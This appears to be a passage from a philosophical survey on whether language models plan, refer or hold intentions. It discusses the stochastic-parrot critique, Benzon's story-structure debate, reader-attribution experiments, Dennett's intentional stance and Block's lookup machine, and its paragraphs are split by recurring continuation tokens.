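gradient for a token = its probability − 1, if it came next in the text
gradient for a token = its probability, if it did not

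Training pushes each token's score in the opposite direction to its gradient. Suppose that after "The Louvre is in" a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7, "London" 0.2 and "Texas" 0.1 (again, invented numbers). If the text continues with "Paris", the gradients are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the score for "Paris" goes up and the other two go down. A single sentence about the Louvre raises "Paris" relative to every alternative, and training on many sentences separates contexts about the French capital from those about Paris, Texas.

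Each weight determines how much one number in a layer affects one number in the next, and no single weight stands for Paris. Rhee thinks a profile is spread over a great many weights. Attention then brings out the part of the profile that suits the context. He explains many hallucinations as cases where the model activates the wrong profile and so writes fluently about the wrong thing.

This helps explain how a model picks the right facts about Paris, but not why the profile is about Paris. The same arithmetic would apply to a network trained on protein sequences. Rhee accepts that mathematics can't create reference from nothing, and he traces it to the people who have visited, governed and argued about the city. He therefore claims only that models may have a derivative kind of reference, which depends on human language and differs from the way people refer.

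## The view that readers supply the planning

Suppose a language model writes a detective story in which a gardener's muddy boots, mentioned on the first page, are the clue that solves the case. A reader will naturally think the boots were put there to set up the ending. Sceptics about planning think the model only produced one likely next token after another, and the reader adds the plan when she looks back over the finished story. A sceptic can still think that "boots" means boots, since words can have their usual meanings even if nothing settled in advance where they would lead.

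### Coherence and the reader

Emily Bender, who devised the octopus example with Koller, published the best-known version of this view a year later. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that readers supply the coherence they find in a model's text. They were writing about models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Older programs usually predicted each word from at most the five before it, whereas GPT-3 could stay on a topic for paragraphs. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3 produced a biography of the leader of the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, that covers his military commands mostly in chronological order.

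Bender and colleagues start from how people understand each other. Speakers leave a lot unsaid, and listeners fill it in by guessing what the speaker believes and wants. Readers do the same with authors they will never meet, building a partial picture of who wrote the text and what the writer meant. Bender and colleagues think we can't help doing this with a model's text too. But a model's training never included sharing thoughts with a listener, so they conclude that its text has no communicative intention, model of the world or model of the reader's mind behind it, and that the implicit meaning readers find is an illusion. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", or a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means random).

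Readers can't supply all of the coherence, though. If you shuffled the sentences of the Wagner biography, the same reader would find it less coherent, so some of the order must come from the process that produced the text. Bender and colleagues could accept this and attribute the order to statistics about what people write. The disagreement is then about how a model gets the order right, and we can't settle that by studying the psychology of readers.

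Their claim that language models do not model the reader's mind also looks doubtful now. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that hidden states in all six models tested represent what the sender of a message was trying to achieve, though three of the models still missed the point in their replies. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the parrot critique is refuted on some interpretations and valid on others, and that it persists because nobody defined it clearly.

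### Wolfram, Benzon and the princess

In the essay *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram (2023) pointed out that ChatGPT's only loop feeds each new token back in as input, and that every pass through the loop produces visible text. In a talk from about the same time, he said that as ChatGPT writes each word "it doesn't have a global plan about what's going to happen", and that it only picks the best next word given what it has already written.

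Bill Benzon, who has spent years studying how stories work, disagreed in a blog post, *The idea that ChatGPT is simply "predicting" the next word* (2023). The many stories he got from ChatGPT in separate sessions kept following the same five stages, which he called Donné (the situation at the start), Disturb, Plan, Execute and Celebrate. One story begins with three sentences about a kind princess called Aurora, and in the fourth a dragon attacks the kingdom. Benzon argued that the story has to stop describing the princess at some point for the plot to advance, and that something must determine when. He compared this to improvising a jazz solo. He doesn't know which notes he will play, but he knows when he has to finish, because convention fixes the number of choruses. He thought ChatGPT had a similarly loose plan, which set conditions for the story without choosing its words.

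When Benzon posted this on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked him to imagine writing the first half of such a story and asking ChatGPT to finish it. ChatGPT would presumably go through the remaining stages as usual, although it couldn't have planned an opening it didn't write. The commenter thought that stories simply have this structure, and that a program that predicts text well will get it right just as it gets grammar right. Another pointed out that people also write stories without knowing what comes next, and can tell from what is already on the page whether they are at the beginning or in the middle.

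The first of these critics also argued that ChatGPT can't have a hidden plan. A human author has thoughts that aren't on the page, but the model's calculation depends only on the tokens so far, so it has "nowhere to put the plan except for plain sight". After "Once upon a time", it must redo from scratch whatever it worked out after "Once upon a".

In the discussion, Benzon came to think that the plan was in the model's weights. The people who wrote the training stories had plans, their stories reflect those plans, and training spreads this structure over 175 billion weights. This gives up much of his original claim. The same weights produce recipes and computer code, so they can't contain a plan for Aurora's story in particular, just as knowing that a sonnet has fourteen lines isn't planning a sonnet. For ChatGPT to have planned her story, some hidden state would have to represent a later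 event, such as the final celebration, while the model was still describing her hair. We would expect the five stages whether or not there was such a state.

### How a rhyme can work without foresight

Rhymes seem to be better evidence of planning, because a good rhyme needs preparation. In a poem about an angry turtle, GPT-3 ended one line with "kind and true" and the next with "he'll be friends with you". Most words that rhyme with "true", such as "stew" and "queue", would sound odd after "with". So GPT-3 seems to have already chosen "you" when it wrote "with".

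A sceptic can explain the rhyme by correlations. In poems, a line that follows one ending in "true" often ends in "you", and its earlier words tend to lead up to "you". Suppose a collection has ten couplets whose first line ends in "true". In six, the second line is "he'll be friends with you", and in the other four it is "the sky was blue".

| Text so far | Next word, with its share of the couplets |
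|---|---|
| … true | "he'll" (0.6) or "the" (0.4) |
| … true / he'll be friends | "with" (1.0) |
| … true / he'll be friends with | "you" (1.0) |
| … true / the sky was | "blue" (1.0) |

A program that only looked up these shares would rhyme every time without representing anything about the last word before reaching it. If you deleted the final word of every second line from the collection, the program would still write "he'll be friends with" after "true", so it can't be writing those words to reach the rhyme.

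This is an instance of the chain rule of probability, which one of the commenters brought up:

probability of a text = P(word 1) × P(word 2, given word 1) × P(word 3, given words 1 and 2) × …

Multiplying the probabilities of each word in "he'll be friends with you" after "true" gives 0.6 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.6, the same as the chance of getting that line by picking one of the ten couplets at random. If the probability of each next word is right, writing word by word produces each text exactly as often as drawing whole texts from the collection does.

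The chain rule supports the sceptic's view because it explains how a text can seem to have been written with its ending in mind. But it doesn't specify how a model computes its probabilities, so Wolfram can't rule out a plan just because ChatGPT writes one word at a time. A model could look up the probabilities for ten couplets, but it also has to continue new poems. To estimate how likely "with" is in a new poem, it might work out which rhyme is coming.

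Reinforcement learning gives the sceptic another explanation. Another commenter imagined a model that begins 10% of its stories with "Once" and 5% with "Happy". The "Once" stories are generic and earn high rewards, while the "Happy" stories attempt Tolstoy's style and fail. Training might then raise "Once" to 90% and lower "Happy" to 1%. The model's choice of first word would then depend on how earlier stories had turned out hundreds of words after they began, but the model wouldn't need to represent any of this when it wrote "Once", just as a young squirrel needn't represent winter to bury nuts before its first one.

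The turtle poem also contains a hint that GPT-3 didn't choose its rhymes in pairs. The first rhyme is "shell" with "tell", in a line about the turtle's mood being so sour that he "cannot tell" its cause. "Shell" suits a poem about a turtle, but "tell" leads away from his anger, as if GPT-3 had found the word only once it needed a rhyme. This judgment is partly a matter of taste, however, and human poets write weak second rhymes too.

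### Puzzles that GPT-4 failed

A stricter test is a puzzle that requires working out the whole answer before writing its first letter. Let f square a number, g add 2 and h multiply by 3. The task is to get from 4 to 50 using each function once. The answer is g(h(f(4))), since 4 squared is 16, three times 16 is 48, and 48 plus 2 is 50. You have to know the whole calculation before you start writing because the function you apply last is written first. In 2023 GPT-4 answered f(g(h(4))), which equals 196. It could calculate that value correctly when asked, so arithmetic wasn't the problem.

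GPT-4 also had trouble unscrambling sentences. Given "broke he saw the", it should have answered "he broke the saw", but it kept using "saw" as a verb, which left no good place for "broke". GPT-4 could recognise a correct answer, but when producing its own, it seems to have chosen words that fitted so far without checking whether the remaining words could still form a sentence.

These results are out of date, since current models solve puzzles of this size and far harder ones. But these models usually write out some reasoning before they answer, and even GPT-4 could find the right order of functions if it first wrote out several attempts. A model that tries all six orders in writing and copies the one that works doesn't need to plan internally. A comparable test would make a current model answer immediately, and would use many such puzzles because a guess is right one time in six.

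GPT-4's failures are good evidence that it didn't look ahead on these puzzles, but they don't show that it never looks ahead. Puzzles like these are probably rare in training text, whereas rhyming poems are common, so a model could have learned to look ahead for rhymes but not for functions. Most people would also need to try a few orders before solving the function puzzle, and that doesn't mean they never plan what they say.

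### What people see in shapes and sentences

Until recently, almost anything that could hold a conversation was a person. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people therefore treat fluent, responsive language as a sign of a mind. But people also attribute minds to things that use no language. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Of the 34 students who were asked only to describe what happened, all but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, who chased, fought or hid from each other.

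The students' story had some basis, because Heider and Simmel had designed the movements. If the students made a mistake, it was to attribute the plan to the triangles. Readers of a model's story might be making a similar mistake. They may be noticing real traces of planning by the people who wrote the training text, as Benzon suggested, and attributing that planning to the model.

Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA is an example with language. It imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords and rearranging the user's own words into a question. It also stored some of the user's remarks that contained "my", to use when it found no keyword. In a conversation Weizenbaum published, a woman says early on that her boyfriend made her come to the session. Much later she mentions bullies, for which ELIZA had no rule, so it uses the stored remark and asks whether the two are connected. The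 question reads as if a therapist had been waiting for the right moment to ask it. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

Recent experiments show that people don't always attribute intentions so readily. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) had 59 Mandarin speakers read short dialogues. In one, somebody says she ate fried chicken all day, and the reply is "You ate so healthily!" The researchers had written every line, but they told 29 participants that the replies came from an AI companion and the other 30 that they came from a person. Afterwards the participants explained the replies that didn't fit the context.

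| How participants explained the reply | Told that an AI wrote it | Told that a person wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 634 | 842 |
| Misunderstanding | 455 | 177 |
| Politeness | 40 | 102 |

Rao and colleagues also recorded brain activity. About half a second after a surprising word, the voltage on the scalp changes in a way that researchers associate with rejecting the literal meaning and looking for an intended one. Irony increased this response by 0.62 microvolts when participants thought a person had written the reply, and by 0.35 when they thought an AI had. So readers supply some of the intention, since the same words seemed more or less deliberate depending on who they thought had written them. But they supplied less when they thought the writer was an AI, and the most common explanation of the AI's replies was still irony.

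People's beliefs about language models also depend on how the models are presented to them. In a study by Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, some of the 470 participants watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the rest watched no video. All of them then rated how far models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. Nine months later, a second study with 604 people found the same effect. The machine and tool videos didn't change these beliefs, though they did affect other attitudes, such as trust.

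In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* by Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), 115 people had more than 2,000 conversations with chatbots that varied in warmth, empathy and competence, which included coherence. Warmth and an apparent grasp of the user's feelings predicted how human-like a chatbot seemed, but competence didn't. This is some evidence against the idea that people see a mind behind text because it is coherent, although the experiment didn't separate coherence from other kinds of competence or ask specifically about planning.

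Readers often don't know that a model wrote the text. In the 2025 study *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, 94.4% of the people who read a model's messages thought a human had written them, compared with 94.7% for messages that people had written. Those who read the model's messages also rated the author as better informed. The author they rated didn't exist, though the messages may still have contained more information.

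The experiment most relevant to planning is about the reasoning that many models write before an answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in this reasoning influenced later ones. They took solutions to school maths problems by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence without random sampling. If the new version differed in meaning, the deleted sentence had influenced the original one. Each of 80 participants then answered 50 questions, choosing the influential sentence from four.

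Participants chose the correct sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and none scored above 48%. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but it was correct in only 40% of those cases. For Qwen-3's texts, accuracy was 20.9%, below chance.

The test may partly explain this. In one question, James runs sprints of 60 metres, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader might well choose the earlier sentence that mentions the 60 metres. But deleting it leaves the same fact in the statement of the problem, so the model can still write the later sentence. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Readers may therefore know which information a sentence needs but fail to predict the effect of deleting one copy of it. Even so, they clearly can't tell from the text how a model produced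 it. The later sentences did depend on earlier ones, and Levy and colleagues found that readers misidentify these links.

### Does a model have nowhere to keep a plan?

A reader's inference that a text was planned can be unjustified even if there was a plan. We know from the rules Weizenbaum published that ELIZA wasn't waiting for the right moment, and its users' gullibility alone wouldn't have shown this. Similarly, an argument that a language model has no plan has to be based on how the model works. The best such argument is that the model has no memory between one word and the next.

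This argument is partly right, because a model's hidden states depend only on its weights and the tokens so far. Two runs of a model on exactly the same text therefore can't differ in the way that two novelists could if they wrote the same first chapter with different murderers in mind. Random sampling doesn't change this, because it affects later calculations only through the tokens it selects.

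Something can depend entirely on a text without being obvious to a reader. The product of two ten-digit numbers depends only on those numbers, but you can't tell what it is just by looking at them. Similarly, a language model's hidden states at "Once upon a time" could represent a dragon long before the word "dragon" appears.

The model also doesn't start from scratch at each token in any sense that would rule out planning. Because attention runs only backwards, adding a token leaves the hidden states at earlier positions unchanged. Software usually stores the keys and values from those positions to avoid recomputing them, but the result is the same either way. If a hidden state at "upon" represented a dragon, attention could pass that information to a position fifty words later. Because of the limit that Beckmann and Queloz describe, a plan that formed near the top of the network would be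 available only near the top, which restricts how a model could use a plan but doesn't prevent it from having one.

Training could also encourage such states. When the training algorithm makes a later token more probable, it adjusts the calculations at earlier positions that feed into that prediction. As another commenter on Benzon's post explained, each position is therefore trained both to predict the next token and to provide information that later positions will use. Some of that information could look like a plan for the rest of the text.

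The half-written story is not evidence against this. A model that reads someone else's opening computes the same hidden states as it would if it had produced those tokens itself after the same prompt, so it would finish the story the same way whether or not those states contained a plan. The commenter who raised the example compared ChatGPT to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go equally well from a position that other players have reached. But AlphaGo searches through possible future moves before each turn, so it can look ahead even when it works everything out afresh.

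A different commenter proposed a test that doesn't require looking inside the model. You ask ChatGPT to think of a number between 1 and 100, reply only "Ready", and then answer yes-or-no questions about the number. The commenter expected ChatGPT not to choose a number until the questions began. To find out, you could copy the conversation at "Ready" and ask different questions in each copy. The hidden states up to that point are identical, so a number represented there would be the same in every copy. If the answers imply 12 in one copy and 80 in another, the model isn't relying on a stored number.

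Consistent answers would be harder to interpret, because a model might favor 37 so strongly that it picked 37 in every copy without having stored it. A model that gave inconsistent answers might still plan stories, where no user interrupts with questions and the opening makes some endings much more likely than others.

By the end of the exchange, the commenter who proposed the number test thought most participants agreed about which calculations ChatGPT performs. The commenter accepted that ChatGPT's stored states contain a lot of information that steers later words, and that someone might reasonably call this a plan, but preferred not to use the word.

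## The view that a plan is whatever best explains the behaviour

The commenter who didn't want to call ChatGPT's stored information a plan treated the question as a choice of words. Interpretationists think it can be decided, because on their view a system has beliefs, intentions or plans if attributing them best explains its behaviour. A reader who thinks the model planned the gardener's muddy boots could be right even if no hidden state represents the ending. She would be projecting only if a simpler account could explain everything the supposed plan explains.

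### Three ways to predict a chess computer

You could predict a chess computer's next move in three ways. You could apply the laws of physics to its circuits. You could read its program and assume that the machine will run it properly. Or you could assume that the computer wants to win, work out its best move, and expect it to play that. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) calls these the physical stance, the design stance and the intentional stance. The intentional stance is the riskiest, because the program may play badly, but it is the only one you could use during a game. It rarely gives you the exact move, but Dennett estimates that it usually rules out about nine-tenths of the legal ones.

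He applies all three stances to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and every other cell goes off. This rule is enough to predict everything that happens on the grid. But some groups of five cells, called gliders, move diagonally across it, and anyone who knows about gliders can predict roughly where one will be without working through the cells. In principle, someone could use gliders and similar shapes to build a computer that plays chess against itself. An observer who realised this could predict the grid's future by looking for white's best move. With only the rule, she would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks.

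Saying that a model only predicts the next token is much like describing the grid by its rule. That description could be complete, and supposing a plan could still make the text far easier to predict.

### What makes a pattern real

A useful assumption can be false, so Dennett has to explain why the chess player is more than a convenient fiction. He starts with a picture made of 900 dots, with ten black dots, then ten white, repeating. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits, and sending the rule takes far fewer. If nine dots break the rule, you can list them at about ten bits each and still save many bits. If a random half of the dots break it, the list takes more bits than the rule saves. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, even if nobody has thought of that description.

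Dennett thinks beliefs and intentions are real in this way because they let us predict what people do with far less effort and not too many mistakes. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which applies the idea to AI agents, quotes an earlier statement of the view that anything we can predict well by treating it as rational is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Astrologers find patterns too, but he remarks that people have got rich only by selling those patterns to others, not by betting on them.

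More than one pattern can be real in the same data. Jones might bet using a simple pattern and lose often, while Brown uses a complicated one that takes longer to work out but loses less often, and both can get rich. Dennett thinks the same can be true of two interpretations of a person. For example, two interpretations of Ella may agree on most of what she will do but disagree about whether she will kill herself, and there may be no deeper fact about which one describes her real beliefs.

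The philosopher Jerry Fodor disagreed because he thought beliefs were real only if matching structures existed in the brain. He would presumably want to find a representation of the murderer's identity in a model's hidden states before crediting the model with a plan. Dennett replies that behaviour can be orderly even if no internal structure neatly matches that order. Birds' wings, for instance, conform to the principles of aerodynamics without representing them.

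### Betting on the next paragraph

Suppose a model has written half of the detective story, and two readers bet on what happens in the next five paragraphs. One supposes that the model is planning to expose the gardener, with the boots as proof. The other goes only by which words tend to follow the last few. We can score their forecasts in bits, where a lower score is better:

bits = −log₂(probability the reader gave to what happened)

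An event takes two bits to encode if the reader gave it a probability of 1/4, and six if she gave it 1/64. A reader who explains the events by a plan must also encode the plan, which takes 12 bits if she chose it from about 4,000 possible plots. All the numbers are invented.

| Reader | Stating the plan | Five paragraphs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses local word statistics, gives each event 1/64 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
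| Supposes a plan, gives each event 1/4 | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Supposes a plan, gives each event 1/16 | 12 | 20 | 32 |

Assuming a plan improves the prediction in the second row but not in the third. Local statistics would do much better if the readers were predicting single words, since almost anyone can guess what follows "once upon a". The model's own probabilities would probably be more accurate than either reader's forecast, but calculating them takes billions of multiplications per token, while the first reader can make her forecast in her head.

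A more serious rival is a reader who knows how detective stories usually go and assumes nothing about this one. She would also expect the boots to come back. To compare her predictions with the first reader's, someone could add a sentence that gives the gardener an alibi and let the model continue. If the model has the alibi exposed as false, and gets round other obstacles too, then assuming a plan predicts something that knowing the genre doesn't. If the model just has the cook accused, knowing the genre is the better guide.

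Lederman and Mahowald give three criteria for a good explanation in the interpretationist's sense: its predictions must be accurate, cover many circumstances that we can specify independently, and be easy to work out. We can easily explain an apple's fall by its desire to fall, but we can't tell when it has this desire except by watching it fall. A plan that a reader thinks of only after finishing the story has the same fault.

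### The writer with no memory

In the comments on *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word*, one commenter imagines an experimenter who shows you a text and asks for the next word. The experimenter then rewinds your brain to its state before the question, adds your word to the text, and asks again. You never remember writing anything, so you can't carry a plan from one word to the next. But if you choose each word carefully, the text will make sense. The commenter says nobody could scientifically distinguish your behaviour from that of someone with a global plan.

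That goes a little too far. Suppose the gardener and the cook are equally good suspects. An ordinary writer can decide on the cook and stick to it for pages before giving any sign of it. You would have to decide again at every word, and a small change in the text could tip you towards the gardener. The experimenter could find out by stopping you at different points and asking who did it. If your answers varied, supposing that you planned to expose the cook wouldn't help anyone predict the story, but supposing that you meant to solve the murder still would. So an interpretationist could attribute the looser plan to you and not the specific one. (A model is better off than you would be, since attention lets it use the hidden states at earlier words.)

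Like AlphaGo, chess engines can play from a position they didn't reach themselves. *You've never talked to a language model* (2023) points out that if you turned the board round mid-game, two people would probably play a bit worse while they made new plans, but two engines would carry on as before. The intentional stance predicts the engines' moves equally well before and after the switch. This supports saying that each engine aims to win with whichever pieces it has, but not that it carried a plan from move to move.

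### Libraries that coin names

Lederman and Mahowald came to interpretationism through a problem about meaning. They start from a view that attributes no beliefs or intentions to models. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people already know. Lederman and Mahowald call their version of this view bibliotechnism. It implies that a model's text can have only derived meaning, as a photocopied page about Shakespeare does.

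But photocopiers don't write new sentences. To explain how a new sentence could have derived meaning, Lederman and Mahowald consider some simpler programs. One picks single words at random from its training text. Like the newspaper scraps drawn out of a hat, the words keep their meanings but don't form a claim. Another takes a real sentence and swaps in a different name, which might give "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false, so it must mean something, and it does so because the program reliably keeps the structure of the original.

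Grammar alone doesn't bind words into a meaningful sentence, since "serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that intelligibility does, meaning that someone could understand the sentence by the conventions of the language. A model trained on gibberish would write gibberish, but models trained on intelligible text nearly always write intelligible text. Their new sentences therefore inherit both the meanings of the words and whatever binds the words together.

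*Does ChatGPT refer with Names* objects that training uses what people wrote only as data about word sequences, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books. Lederman and Mahowald can answer that a photocopier responds only to ink, yet its copies preserve the words and their sense. They care whether the process as a whole does this reliably, and counting "and" preserves neither.

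Lederman and Mahowald find a harder problem in names that a model makes up. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent a new name for that person, and give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, had a role in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name refers to Robespierre. But nobody had used the name for him before, so it can't have inherited that reference from the training text. They consider whether other people's intentions could supply the reference.

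| Whose intentions | Their objection |
|---|---|
| The people who rated the model's answers | Models without that training could probably do the task too |
| The developers | Two teams could build the same model, one for chatting and one for measuring how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if its words had meaning only for the first team |
| The user | The name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the prompt |
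| The reader | If a frog croaked something like "rain" only before wet days, a listener could learn about the weather from it, but the croak wouldn't be a word |

On a standard theory, a person introduces a name by intending to use it for somebody. If the model had such an intention, "Marion Starlight" would be no more puzzling than a nickname. Interpretationists already have some reason to think that models have intentions, because attributing intentions to them makes much of what they write easier to predict. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that invented names are some further evidence that models have intentions. They also have some sympathy for the alternative view that the invented names don't mean anything.

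The example is weaker than it looks, because Saint-Just also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and went to the guillotine on the same day as Robespierre. GPT-4 may not have settled on either man, just as ChatGPT may not choose a number when it says "Ready". You could copy the conversation and ask in each copy who Marion Starlight was. An intention to describe Robespierre would explain a lot if the answer was always Robespierre, but very little if it was sometimes Saint-Just.

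In their other example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts, and uses those names to describe it. Each name clearly goes with one part. But this clarity also makes an intention seem less necessary, since the ordinary conventions for labels might connect the names to the parts.

### What chatbots want, and who wants it

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) divide the question of whether chatbots have beliefs, desires and intentions into whether they have internal representations and whether they have the right dispositions to act. The second question matters more to an interpretationist. A hidden state that represents the cook as the murderer isn't a plan if it makes no difference to what the model writes.

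Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, tries to avoid arguing about what real beliefs are by saying that models have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. As *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) explains, a quasi-belief is exactly what an interpretationist would call a belief, but Chalmers is introducing a term, not a theory of belief. We could similarly say that a model quasi-plans its stories. People with different theories of mind could then agree about what the model will write next while still disagreeing about whether it really plans.

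Chalmers also asks what has these states, and thinks it is a virtual entity tied to a single conversation thread. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks a lasting conversation partner of this kind is an illusion, because a data centre in Vancouver might produce one reply and a data centre in Virginia the next, with only the conversation's text connecting them. This is like the writer with no memory, except that each reply may come from a different writer.

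In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply to Birch that the character you talk to is a real pattern in the exchange between you and the model, not something inside one machine, so it can survive a move to another. They argue that such characters plausibly have minds if interpretationism is true, but they don't claim that it is.

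Keeling and Street accept that characters don't always count as separate minds. When Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen in a game of Dungeons & Dragons, you can predict much of the queen's behaviour by treating her as intolerant. But Roberta's own mind explains that behaviour more simply, so we needn't count the queen as a second mind. Keeling and Street think chatbots are different. Whether they are seems to depend on how much the model resembles Roberta. If a tendency to please users shows through every character a model plays, that tendency may predict the conversation better than the character's supposed wishes do.

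Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 describing chatbots as playing roles, because they worried that ordinary psychological words make these systems sound too much like people. In the simpler version of their proposal, a chatbot plays a single character. In the more careful version, it keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the conversation goes on. In a game of twenty questions, for example, it may keep open every object that fits its replies so far.

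An actor who plays Macbeth doesn't plan to kill anyone, although Macbeth does. Similarly, if a model is playing a role, a reader can say that the character has a plan without saying that the model has one. This distinction helps less with AI agents. If a model plays an assistant who intends to delete a file, and the model then deletes it, the assistant's intention was the best guide to what happened. In *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, Shanahan (2024) puts "merely" in quotation marks when discussing the idea that chatbots merely play roles.

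### The machine that looks everything up

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that converses perfectly without thinking. Its programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. To keep the replies in character, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When you type a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints the next line. After your second sentence, it does the same with the conversations that begin with the three lines so far. Block says that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

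The same seems true of its plans. If the machine sets up a joke and delivers the punchline ten minutes later, it does so because a programmer wrote the conversation with the punchline in mind. Yet you could predict its replies very well by supposing that Aunt Bertha was at the other end, planning her jokes.

Lederman and Mahowald say that ELIZA has no beliefs, even if it fools someone for an hour, because its simple rules explain its mistakes and beliefs don't. That argument doesn't cover Block's machine, which takes its replies from a list and makes no mistakes within the hour. An interpretationist could accept that the machine has plans, which is hard to believe. She could say that the plans belong to the programmers, but she would need to know the machine's history to say so. Or she could add that behaviour shows planning only if it doesn't come from a list. Block points out that anyone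 who adds such a condition concedes his main claim, that it matters how a system produces its behaviour.

Language models can't work like this machine, at least not in general. Block considers a rough estimate that there are 10¹⁵ sensible twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The number doesn't undermine his argument, which requires only that the machine be logically possible. But a model has far too few weights to store such a list, so it has to work out most of its replies. Block's example is therefore a good reason to look inside a model before deciding whether it plans, but it gives little reason to expect no plan there.

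### Thermostats

DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism attributes mental states to artificial systems too freely. Critics often use the example of a thermostat, whose behaviour we can predict by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder. But we can predict it just as easily by knowing that it turns on the heating below 20 degrees, so the want and the belief add nothing.

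This reply is less convincing for thermostats that learn how long a house takes to warm up and start the heating earlier on cold mornings so that it is warm by seven. Here "it plans to have the house warm by seven" usefully summarises many different starting times. An interpretationist could accept that such a thermostat plans in a very thin sense. Lederman and Mahowald are similarly relaxed about fish, which have beliefs and desires on many theories, and they note that few people worry about sardines being superintelligent. But, as with the oven controller's states, if we lower the requirements for planning, we learn less from the fact that a model plans about how far it resembles a novelist.

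*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the design stance is enough for hammers and ordinary software, but not for language models, because in practice we can't tell their text from people's. That doesn't follow, because two systems can produce similar text for different reasons. When a model gets a logic problem right by using an accidental pattern in its training data, that pattern explains the answer better than any belief about logic.

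### Aims that change with the prompt

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that it can be much harder to attribute beliefs to models than to people or animals, partly because a change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe. The same model can play a polite shop assistant in one conversation and a pirate in the next, and models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part.

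A model may have plans even if its aims change with the prompt. People's aims also change when they start a new job, and we can often predict what they will do from the job. Similarly, if a prompt asks for a story in which the cook is the culprit, a reader can predict much of what the model will write. An interpretationist can attribute the plan to the model with that prompt, or to the character it is playing, without supposing that the model has the same aims with every prompt.

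The objection is more serious if details that shouldn't matter, such as the spelling of the cook's name, change who the murderer is. We would then have to run the model before we knew which plan to attribute, so attributing one would save no effort. Lederman and Mahowald say something similar about beliefs. Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model adds, without any evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard. The model can still count as believing this if it later says that Lu's office is in Cambridge. If its answers to further questions about Lu were wildly inconsistent, attributing the belief would explain nothing.

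## Do models trained on text track the structure of the world?

You could draw a fairly good map from a table of driving times between cities, because the times depend on where the cities are. What people write also depends on the world, so a language model trained only on words might end up with hidden states arranged like a map or a colour wheel.

Several positions on meaning depend on whether models track the structure of the world. Piantadosi and Hill think relations between concepts are a large part of meaning, so their position requires models to have learned those relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière's position requires models to have and use states that carry information about the world. Bender and Koller, by contrast, assumed that their imagined octopus would learn only patterns among messages.

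Researchers usually look for such states with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from hidden states. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a probe might read that the subject is plural. But a probe can also find information that the model never uses, so researchers change the hidden state and see how the output changes. If removing the information about number makes the model write "is" where it would have written "are", the model was using that information. Millière and Buckner describe a further test for cases where the model gets the verb wrong without any intervention. If the probe reads the wrong number, and correcting the hidden state corrects the verb, the model probably made the mistake because it misrepresented the subject's number.

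### A model that learned Othello from lists of moves

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so you have to follow the whole game to know each disc's colour.

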